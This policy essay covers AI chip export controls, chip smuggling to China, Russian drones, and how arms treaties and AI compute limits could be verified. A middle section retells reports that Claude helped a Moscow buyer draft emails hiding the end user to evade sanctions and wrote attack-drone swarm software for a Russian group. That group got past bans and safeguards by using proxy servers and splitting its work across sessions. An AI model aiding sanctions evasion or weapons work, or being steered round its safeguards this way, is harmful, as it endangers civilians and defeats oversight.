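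The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that the alleged scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China. Proof of this would be strong evidence that the people involved knew they were breaking the law, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason to build a replica server for an inspector. The Justice Department also says that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radars, but prosecutors don't have to show that any of the chips helped to build a weapon.

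The Shao indictment resembles earlier cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, shipments routed through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods, and mentions an inspection that involved 2,107 servers. An inspector who only counts boxes can miss dummy servers, but opening or switching on 2,000 servers takes a long time. Chips that could report their own location would make the check faster. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) notes that the responsible agency has a small budget compared with the trade it polices.

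Some of the trade starts with a purchase inside the United States. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies there had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A sale from Nvidia to a company in California is not normally an export, so BIS may not learn of the chips until someone tries to send them abroad, and perhaps not even then.

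### How far China is behind

The controls have probably slowed China down despite smuggling on this scale. A buyer who depends on smugglers pays more, cannot plan deliveries and gets little help from the manufacturer. Hiding 100,000 chips in one data centre is also harder than hiding 1,000 in each of a hundred.

China cannot easily replace the missing chips with its own. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this partly to American controls on chipmaking machines, which raise the cost of mass-producing chips. Chinese chips also come with worse software. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years and to accept higher costs when they had to use domestic ones.

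The decision to sell the H200 shows how quickly a government can give up some of this lead. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an average estimate that the Chinese company Huawei could make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, and puts the American limit on sales to China at about 900,000. If Chinese customers bought that many, they would legally get more than twice Huawei's estimated 2026 output, and more than smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

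### A cheap computer in a Russian drone

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 used a commercially available Nvidia chip to steer itself, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The chip was probably much less powerful than an H100. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in another Russian attack drone, the V2U. Nvidia sells this small computer for robots and cameras, and basic versions cost a few hundred dollars. Gupta and Reddie estimate that it is roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200.

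The rules on data-centre chips do not cover such a computer, but the rule on Russian military use does. A distributor who knowingly sells one to a Russian drone maker commits a crime, whatever the computer costs, and so does a trader in Dubai who knowingly forwards it. It is hard to find these people and to prove what they knew. Nvidia sells to distributors, who sell to smaller dealers, and an engineer can buy ten of these computers with cash from a shop in Shenzhen. American agents cannot search that shop, though American law may apply to the sale.

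Captured Russian weapons contain many Western parts despite export controls. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), by the British think tank RUSI, found at least 450 different foreign parts, most from American companies, in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the Kyiv School of Economics, traced 2,797 foreign parts and found that 95% came from companies based in countries that had joined the controls. Finding a part does not prove that its maker broke the law, because Russia may have bought it before the war or through several resellers. But the Kyiv study also found that Russia's imports of the goods its arms industry most needs were only about 10% lower in 2023 than before the full-scale invasion.

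The Bank of Finland's research institute found that Chinese sellers raised their prices for controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for buyers elsewhere. An increase that large is a serious burden for someone buying an expensive machine tool, but it adds only about $260 to the price of a $300 computer, which is unlikely to stop anyone from building a drone.

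Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau whose methods came to light because he or she used the American company's AI model, Claude. The manager wanted German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and several thousand solar wafers for use in space. Claude helped the manager look for middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong and draft emails that hid who would use the goods. The aim, stated openly in briefings for the manager's director, was to get round European controls by going through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

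Prosecutors rarely get clearer evidence of intent, but the manager is in Moscow, so they would have to look for the middlemen and perhaps the sellers. The emails asked for delivery to Russia for an unnamed research organisation, which should have made any European seller suspicious.

Russia can also get drone technology by stealing it. Anthropic says that another group, which it links to Russian espionage, stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Licensing rules could not have prevented these thefts because the victims had not exported anything.

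### Drone software written with Claude

The drone's recognition model and control software may not need to be shipped. Anthropic reported that a group in Russia had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. The group called the project DronDoc or Serafim.

The group's drones were meant to share information, locate enemy drone pilots from their control signals, steer by camera and decide when to explode. A small language model on board could choose targets, including people, without a human decision. To train the recognition software, the group rented a server and used Ukrainian combat footage, labelling targets "enemy" or "friendly", with Russian systems as friendly. It also tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, though Anthropic does not claim that a drone ever flew with the software.

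Anthropic thinks these were freelancers rather than part of the Russian state. They claimed funding from the defence ministry and from Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, which The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) notes is sometimes compared to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Anthropic could not verify the funding claims. Work for the ministry would make it easier to treat the group as a military user under export controls.

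American export controls apply unevenly to the ways in which such a group could get AI:

| What the group does | American export rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buys advanced chips | Licence needed for Russia, China and many other countries |
| Rents 760 or more H100s | Licence needed for the chips if the exporter knows about the use |
| Rents one server | Usually none |
| Downloads a published model | Usually none, because published software is mostly outside the rules |
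| Obtains the weights of an unpublished model | No specific entry on the control list, though end-use rules probably apply |
| Uses a lab's model over the internet | Usually none, so access depends mainly on the lab's terms |

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created a specific entry for the weights of unpublished models above a compute threshold. The November 2026 rule removed that entry, so labs no longer have a general rule on weights to consult. The Commerce Department can still act against a single company, as its order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

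### What the lab could do

Anthropic already barred users in Russia, but the group got around this by sending its traffic through rented servers in other countries, which costs a few dollars a month. When Anthropic discovered the project, it banned the accounts, but the group had been working since mid-May and still had the code it had saved. Anthropic used what it had learned to improve its safeguards and has introduced new classifiers, programs that screen for requests about explosives and weapons development.

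The company could check users' identities before letting them use its most capable tools. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring similar checks by companies that rent out computing power. An identity check would have made the Russian group's work harder but would not have caught everything, because eight of the group's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. A front company with real documents might also have passed.

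The work itself was a better sign, since few honest customers write software that detonates a drone near a person. But the users in Anthropic's weapons-development cases split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. To detect this, the lab would have to compare sessions and accounts, which requires keeping records that some business customers pay it not to keep. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, requests from a group in Yemen that was building guided rockets. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

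Account bans may not last either. In a case involving virus research, one operator returned within days under new identities. Labs could limit this by sharing details of banned users with each other, as Anthropic says it did where these groups had used other platforms. A banned user could still download an open-weight model, and a Chinese researcher who built targeting software with Claude was already running another model on an internal network.

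Anthropic probably broke no export law in the Russian case, because the users deceived it and it acted once it knew. It would have been in a much worse position if it had found the drone project and kept the accounts open for the money. It could also see far more of this project than it can see of the Pentagon's work on classified networks.

### The LLM Mirage

Gupta and Reddie think American policy has wrongly focused on the computing power used to build AI systems. They use the name "LLM Mirage" for the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on this computing power. Officials like this measure because they can count chips and inspect data centres, while intentions and battlefield effects are much harder to measure. But a system built with far less computing power than any of the thresholds can still work well as a weapon.

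Their best example is the Ukrainian army, which uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models and runs them on Jetson Orins. They also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Training compute figures support their argument. The drone maker's recognition model, described in the discussion of the Sanders bill, took 6 × 10^18 calculations to train. One H100 could do that in about four hours, and the 760 H100s that a data centre may provide to a Chinese company under the new rule could do it in 20 seconds.

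Gupta and Reddie add that limits on chips have not stopped China from training strong general-purpose models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used chips that complied with the rules. They also argue that thresholds are easy to bargain away. Because nobody had defined "weaponization", the administration could drop the AI Diffusion Rule and approve H200 sales without having to show that the danger had changed.

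Large models can do military work that small ones cannot. A small recognition model can find a tank, but it cannot break into a network, read thousands of intercepted messages or help plan a thousand strikes a day. Large models also help people build weapons that run small models. Claude wrote much of the software around the small model that the Russian group's drones would have carried. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models were not as good at improving drone or missile software.

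This reply shows that large models are militarily important, but it supports controlling access to them more than it supports controlling chips. The Russian group could use Claude with a subscription and a way to hide its location, without importing an advanced chip. Chip controls help in such a case only if they leave the group's other options, such as Chinese models, noticeably worse.

Gupta and Reddie do not dismiss computing power, but they want an independent public body to test what systems can do, such as how well a model recognises targets when the camera is damaged, and to adjust the controls to the results. The tests would be useful, but it is less clear how officials should act on the results. If a test showed that a $300 computer could guide a drone to a person, the Commerce Department would have to restrict exports of a product used in warehouses and farm machines to most of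 the world, or accept that it could not control it. Gupta and Reddie would exempt a crop-monitoring model that needs "substantial retraining" to find military targets, but retraining that takes four hours on one chip is not substantial.

This criticism also applies to only part of the law. The end-use rule for Russia has no compute threshold and already covers even the cheapest computer. The rule is hard to enforce because the goods are small and easy to resell, and better tests would not change that.

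### The exporting state and its allies

Export controls do not restrict what a country builds for its own army. The targeting software used during the American strikes on Iran came from American companies, so the Pentagon did not need an export licence for it. Close allies often get easier terms. Since 2024, Britain and Australia have been able to receive much American military technology without individual licences.

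A government can use export licences to influence an ally. In May 2024 the United States held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs to Israel because of Israeli plans to attack Rafah. It could similarly license a drone only if the mode in which the drone picks its own targets is locked. But the next administration released the bombs in January 2025, and could remove a condition on software just as easily.

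Courts occasionally make a government apply its own export rules to a friendly country. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, citing a clear risk of serious violations of the law of war. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that assessing that risk was up to the government, but ordered it to reassess the licence within six weeks. Campaigners would find it harder to bring such a case in the United States, where courts rarely review export licensing decisions.

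## Treaty verification

Export controls don't limit what a government builds for its own army. A treaty can limit what armies have, but a government that gives up a weapon will want to know that its rivals have given it up too. Verification is how it finds out, though rarely with certainty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim of verification as making each side more confident in the other, usually by detecting violations.

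### The parts of verification

Verifying a treaty involves declaring, monitoring, inspecting, judging and responding. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to February 2026, provided for each of these in some form. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers.

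Under New START, the United States and Russia regularly exchanged data on the number and status of their weapons. They also had to show each other new types, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Each monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence equipment, and the treaty forbade either side to obstruct this monitoring. Inspectors from each side could visit the other's declared sites up to 18 times a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

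Each government judged for itself whether the other was complying. A joint commission met to discuss problems, but no court could settle a dispute. The treaty set no penalties, so a government that found a breach could complain, withhold its own data or leave.

Inspectors also need something they can measure. The 1987 INF Treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and argues that AI has no comparable test. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence about a model's dangers that experts everywhere would accept.

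### What 128 agreements provide for

Many arms control agreements have no checks on compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements by the kind of oversight they provide. Despite the title, the agreements date from 1817, when Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, to 2021. The data come from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, and the team analysed them at a two-day research event in April 2026.

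| Level of oversight | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states declare |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, but there is no binding procedure |
| None | The agreement provides for no oversight |

The last group is the largest, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40% of the total. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

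Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse when trust breaks down. Their count doesn't establish this, because it records each agreement's provisions, not whether states complied. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, none of which has compliance measures. But armies lost little by giving up those weapons. Armies expect much more from autonomous drones, so they would be more tempted to cheat and more afraid that others were cheating.

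The parties to New START, one of the two verified agreements from the 2010s, stopped inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). Russia stopped exchanging data, and the United States then withheld its own. American officials continued to monitor Russia by satellite and other intelligence. They concluded that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads at times in 2024. Monitoring was therefore still useful without inspections and data exchanges, but less precise.

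In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. American officials want a new agreement to cover China's growing arsenal too, but China says it will not join disarmament talks at this stage. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That agreement did not require any of them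 to give up warheads.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have also left the Mine Ban Treaty. They gave notice in the summer of 2025, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. They border Russia, which never joined, and they wanted to be able to mine their frontiers. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war is over. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no clause that allows this.

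The Mine Ban Treaty requires its parties to report on the mines they are destroying and lets them request an inquiry if they suspect a violation. Campaign groups also publish their own monitoring reports, which Gubrud and Altmann regard as the treaty's real verification system. But the five countries that left the treaty did so openly instead of cheating, so stricter inspections would not have kept them in. Russia's neighbours would face the same pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons if Russia stayed outside it.

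### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones fairly easily. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that they could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. A ban on only autonomous weapons would let armies keep remote-controlled ones, and the difference between the two may be "just a setting", as Kallenborn (2025) puts it in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*.

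An inspector could in principle read a drone's software. Altmann thinks armed forces would find this much too intrusive, and that it would prove little because they could load a different version after the inspector left. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that code is hard to interpret even when it is well documented, and an army could obscure or encrypt it.

A drone's hardware is only partial evidence of whether it is autonomous. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly attacks on its own, but a drone with an antenna may do so too. Ordinary processors can also run small recognition models, though more slowly than specialised AI chips, so Kallenborn seems too confident in treating the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous.

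The development of autonomous weapons may be easier to detect. Gubrud and Altmann expect the most powerful ones, such as large swarms, to need extensive testing under computer control, which an army would struggle to hide. A software update for a drone already in service is harder to detect, especially if the army is at war and can test the update on the enemy.

### A sealed record of every attack

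The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack. Their treaty would require an accountable human to select every target and order every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with an exception for supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells. A new international organisation would check compliance.

For a drone that fires a missile and returns to base, the proposal would work like this:

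1. The army registers the drone with the organisation. The operator and the responsible commander have personal digital keys, and the drone will not work without them.
2. The operator selects a target and orders the drone to fire. A "black box" in the control station stores the video and other data that the operator saw, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander.
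3. Another black box on the drone records the launch of the missile and the exact time.
4. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each record. A "glass box" stores the hash with a time stamp. It gets its name from the fact that its hardware and software are open for everyone to examine.
5. The control station sends its hash and time stamp to a glass box on the drone. If they arrive, the two were in contact. The time of the order must also be earlier than the time of the launch.
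6. Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits, or the army sends them over a secure channel.
7. Some months later, the organisation chooses certain attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the full records. It calculates the hashes again and compares them with the ones it already has.

The army keeps the full records and hands over only those that the organisation asks for, after they have lost their military value. Altmann suggests a delay of months, but probably not much more than a year. Until then the organisation has only hashes and time stamps. Nobody can reconstruct a video from a hash, so a hacker who broke into the database would learn little beyond the times of attacks. The organisation also never sees the targeting software, so governments that refuse to share source code, such as Türkiye's, should find the proposal easier to accept.

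Suppose a drone fires at a lorry at 14:03:07 without an order. The army later edits the record to show an operator approving the shot at 14:03:02. Changing even one bit of a record changes its hash, so the edited record no longer matches the hash that the organisation collected. To avoid detection, the army would have to invent a false record with the same hash as the original. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit hashes, so each attempt would have about one chance in 10^77 of success, and no computer could make enough attempts.

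A million hashes at 32 bytes each would take up only 32 megabytes. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks and the necessary software exists.

The organisation could also manage with a fairly small sample. If an army carried out 1% of its recorded attacks without an operator, a random sample of 300 records would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such attack. If the share were 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 26%.

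### How an army could cheat

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the attack, but not that the record was true to begin with. An army could feed staged video and a false command into the recorder while the drone chose its own target, and the glass box would seal the false record. Inspectors would check the equipment from time to time but would not be in the control station during a battle. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to systematically study cheating and ways to prevent it.

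An army could also use unregistered drones with no recording equipment. The organisation would then have to learn about the attacks from witnesses, online videos or the other side in the war. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the army's operators could plausibly steer. But Kallenborn warns that drones following programmed GPS routes can also look like a coordinated swarm. Drones changing their behaviour in response to events would be stronger evidence.

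Wreckage could provide better evidence. Armies that use many drones also lose many, and investigators may recover flight logs, images and software. However, sophisticated military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

In other attacks, the record would be genuine, but the operator would merely have approved whatever the computer proposed. The organisation could notice, for example, that an operator had approved 40 targets in two minutes. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold their fire unless they can tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An army that depends on decision-support software to find targets could hardly meet this strict standard.

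The scheme is least developed for drones that explode on impact, which include many of the cheapest ones. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station then calculate both hashes. The army would therefore hold all the evidence in one place. If jamming cut the connection after the operator had marked a vehicle, the station would have a record of that choice but not of what the drone hit.

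Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider putting a secure chip, which they call a "guarantee processor", in a drone. The chip could prove to other countries that the drone needs a human's approval to attack, or block it from operating without that approval. They call the idea "quite speculative". Nobody has worked out how to turn such a rule into something a chip can check, or how to stop an army from replacing the chip once a war begins.

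Altmann's scheme uses simpler technology. Governments could try it before they agree on a ban, without waiting for the CCW experts, who have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. A trusted intermediary could keep hashes of the recordings made by governments that volunteered, and later confirm that the recordings were authentic.

### Checking who trains large models

A treaty might also limit the general-purpose models that armies get from frontier labs. Training these models takes thousands of chips, so there is more for inspectors to find. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task into checking that declared uses of chips are reported accurately and are permitted, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so strengthening the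 others does little good.

The report proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job. They are security features in the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart examine many of the same methods and put more emphasis on physical inspections. The main methods differ greatly in how soon states could use them:

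| Method | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Inspectors follow chips from the factory until their owners destroy them | Could begin with inspections and paperwork, but has to find existing chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could begin at once if governments allowed access |
| On-chip devices | Chips report their location, sign records of their work or refuse forbidden work | Partial versions exist, but they are probably not secure enough against governments |
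| Taps and sensors | Devices beside the chips measure data traffic or power use | Need more research and possibly millions of devices |
| Re-running samples | Inspectors repeat parts of a training run and compare the results | Needs computers that both sides trust and better tests for fakes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff answer questions or report violations | Could begin soon, but nobody knows how well it would work |

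Registers and inspections can show where chips are but not what they are being used for. A register based on sales records would also miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably taken into China. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. They think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, since developers could combine several groups of, say, 5,000 chips.

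To re-run samples of a training run, inspectors need the lab's code, its data and the copies of the model it saved during training. They might repeat steps 40,000 to 41,000 and check whether the result is roughly the same. The inspectors would provide the computers, and the lab would control what information left the room. The inspectors would then add up the work they had confirmed. If a data centre's 10,000 chips ran for 90 days and declared work accounted for 880,000 of the 900,000 chip-days, the missing 20,000 could provide less than 1% of the computing power for a run of 10^26 calculations.

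On-chip devices could show in more detail what a chip had done, but an inspector has to trust them. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies of this kind. They calculate that replacing 4 million insecure data-centre chips would cost about $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of separate guarantee processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

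Inspectors would have to check that nobody had tampered with these processors in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 63% for 1,000 devices but only 0.1% for one. A government would need many compromised devices to train a large model secretly, but perhaps only one to extract a finished model.

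Interviews and whistleblower programmes are simpler, and they rely on large projects needing many people. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and the one on Google's Gemini listed 1,254. A government would find it hard to keep that many people quiet, but it could choose a small, loyal team and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs. They want strict limits on what inspectors can ask, because staff know trade secrets unrelated to the treaty.

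Most of the technical methods still need years of research, according to Scher and Thiergart, though better physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a government that let inspectors live beside its largest data centres would need fewer chips with built-in verification features.

### From 29,000 chips to one

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 calculations, the threshold in Senator Hawley's testing bill. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about what an H100 can manage, would take about 2.9 million days to reach that limit. A lab that wanted to finish in 100 days would therefore need about 29,000 chips. With cooling, these would use roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. The lab would find it hard to hide a data center that size from satellites, electricity companies and its own staff.

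One chip running for three days performs about 10^20 calculations, a millionth as many, which would be more than enough to train many recognition models. Armies rarely publish training figures for the models in their weapons, but figures exist for civilian models. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017), by Yang You and colleagues, puts the training of ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, at 10^18 calculations. The drone maker's model in the earlier example took 6 × 10^18.

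| Training | Calculations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Run at the treaty limit | 10^26 | About 7,900 years |
| Three days' work by one chip | 10^20 | 3 days |
| Drone maker's model (invented example) | 6 × 10^18 | About 4 hours |
| ResNet-50 | 10^18 | About 42 minutes |

Inspectors who count computing power therefore have almost no chance of finding a small military model. A 1% error in their figures for a 29,000-chip data centre could hide about 170,000 models like the drone maker's.

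Baker and colleagues' methods cover the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, but they concede that for narrow military purposes "small-scale AI may often suffice". Checking smaller projects would mean intruding on small computer clusters and even personal computers. Aarne and Petrie add that a chip would have trouble detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was "dropping packages or bombs".

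Limits on computing power could still cover the large models that help plan strikes or break into networks, at least for some time. As chips and training methods improve, a government will need fewer chips to train a model of the same ability, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can last indefinitely. Small models in drones instead need checks based on evidence of how armies use them.

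### Responding to a breach

Inspectors will often find ambiguous evidence. An army might fail to produce three of 300 requested records and blame a fire at the base. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses for AI agreements. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and then investigate the problem. If that failed, they could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips involved, or other states could impose partial penalties. A refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation.

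It may also be unclear who is to blame for a violation. If a company trains a forbidden model on rented chips, the company, the data centre's owner and the government might each deny knowing about it. Baker and colleagues would require owners and governments to report violations. An owner or government that could reasonably have detected the model but didn't report it would then come under suspicion.

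If a violation is serious and clear, other states can impose sanctions, restrict exports or stop sharing the benefits of AI. They can also break the same rule, or even attack the facilities involved. Most of these responses also hurt the states that use them. The threat of copying a violation may deter cheating, but carrying it out means that two states are violating the treaty.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile, its case therefore depended on intelligence, much of it secret. Russia denied the accusation, and after five years of argument the United States left the treaty. Russia kept the missile, and the United States was free to develop similar ones.

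Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses proposals for an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI, under which the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any party could then stop the others' development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system exists yet, in which case material penalties would matter little to the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trade with those without it. An army that is losing a war may care even less about its reputation.

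### Leaving a treaty

A government that no longer wants to comply can usually withdraw legally. Finke looked at earlier arms control and environmental agreements and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Instead, they mainly cover withdrawal by individual parties, and several let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

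| Treaty | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan, in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea, though many states do not accept that it has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States, which left in 2002 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Six months, or until the end of a war | Five European states in 2025 |
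| New START (2010) | Three months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement limiting training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

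Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could resume larger training runs before the outside country was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no such country.

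This reasoning does not work for autonomous drones. A party could prepare the software and train its crews during the notice period, then switch its drones to the forbidden mode as soon as the period ended. Longer notice would help the other parties only if they used the time to improve their air defences or persuade that party to stay. Copying the Mine Ban Treaty's rule would at least stop a party from legally leaving during a war, when it would most want to use such drones. But Ukraine's suspension of that treaty in 2025 suggests that a government fighting for survival may not obey such a rule.

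## Using the tools together: chemical weapons and three test cases

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a development ban, criminal law, permits, trade limits and inspection. More than 190 states have joined it. Egypt and North Korea have not, and Israel signed but never ratified it.

### One treaty, several tools

Parties to the Convention may not develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. Like the ban on biological weapons, this one depends on purpose. It allows toxic chemicals for uses such as medicine and farming but covers any poison meant as a weapon, even if it is not on any list. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The head of the Organisation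 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each party to pass criminal laws against everything the treaty forbids, apply them to its citizens abroad, and give other parties legal help. Under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter, a person who knowingly develops a chemical weapon, or helps someone else to, can go to prison for any number of years. If somebody dies as a result, the sentence is life imprisonment or death. The attorney general can also sue for up to $100,000 per violation, and then only has to show that the violation more likely than not took place.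 The president can take away the offender's right to export.

A law this broad can cover conduct it was not meant for. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a door knob and car door to hurt her husband's lover. The chemicals burned the victim's thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover such personal disputes.

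The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with stricter rules for those that have fewer peaceful uses:

| List | Example | Rules at home | Rules on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Research, medicine and protection only, with at most one tonne in the whole country | Only between parties, with 30 days' notice |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | Plants that handle more than a tonne a year must declare it | Only between parties |
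| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it | Buyers outside the treaty must certify the end use |

The OPCW has roughly 500 staff. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, close to the price of one F-35 fighter, and €33.2 million of that is for verification (OPCW, 2025). In 2025 its inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 39 countries. Of these, 130 were plants that make no listed chemicals but might be convertible to weapons production. About 5,000 sites are open to such visits, so the average site would be inspected once every 25 years, though inspectors visit the riskier ones more often. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, according to the Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), but it planned only 210 for 2026. In late 2025, 32 states were behind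 with their contributions.

A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the other party may not refuse. No party did so in the treaty's first 28 years, perhaps because a government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a similar demand in return.

The Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared stocks. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last of these stocks, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023. That was 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, but inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared weapons.

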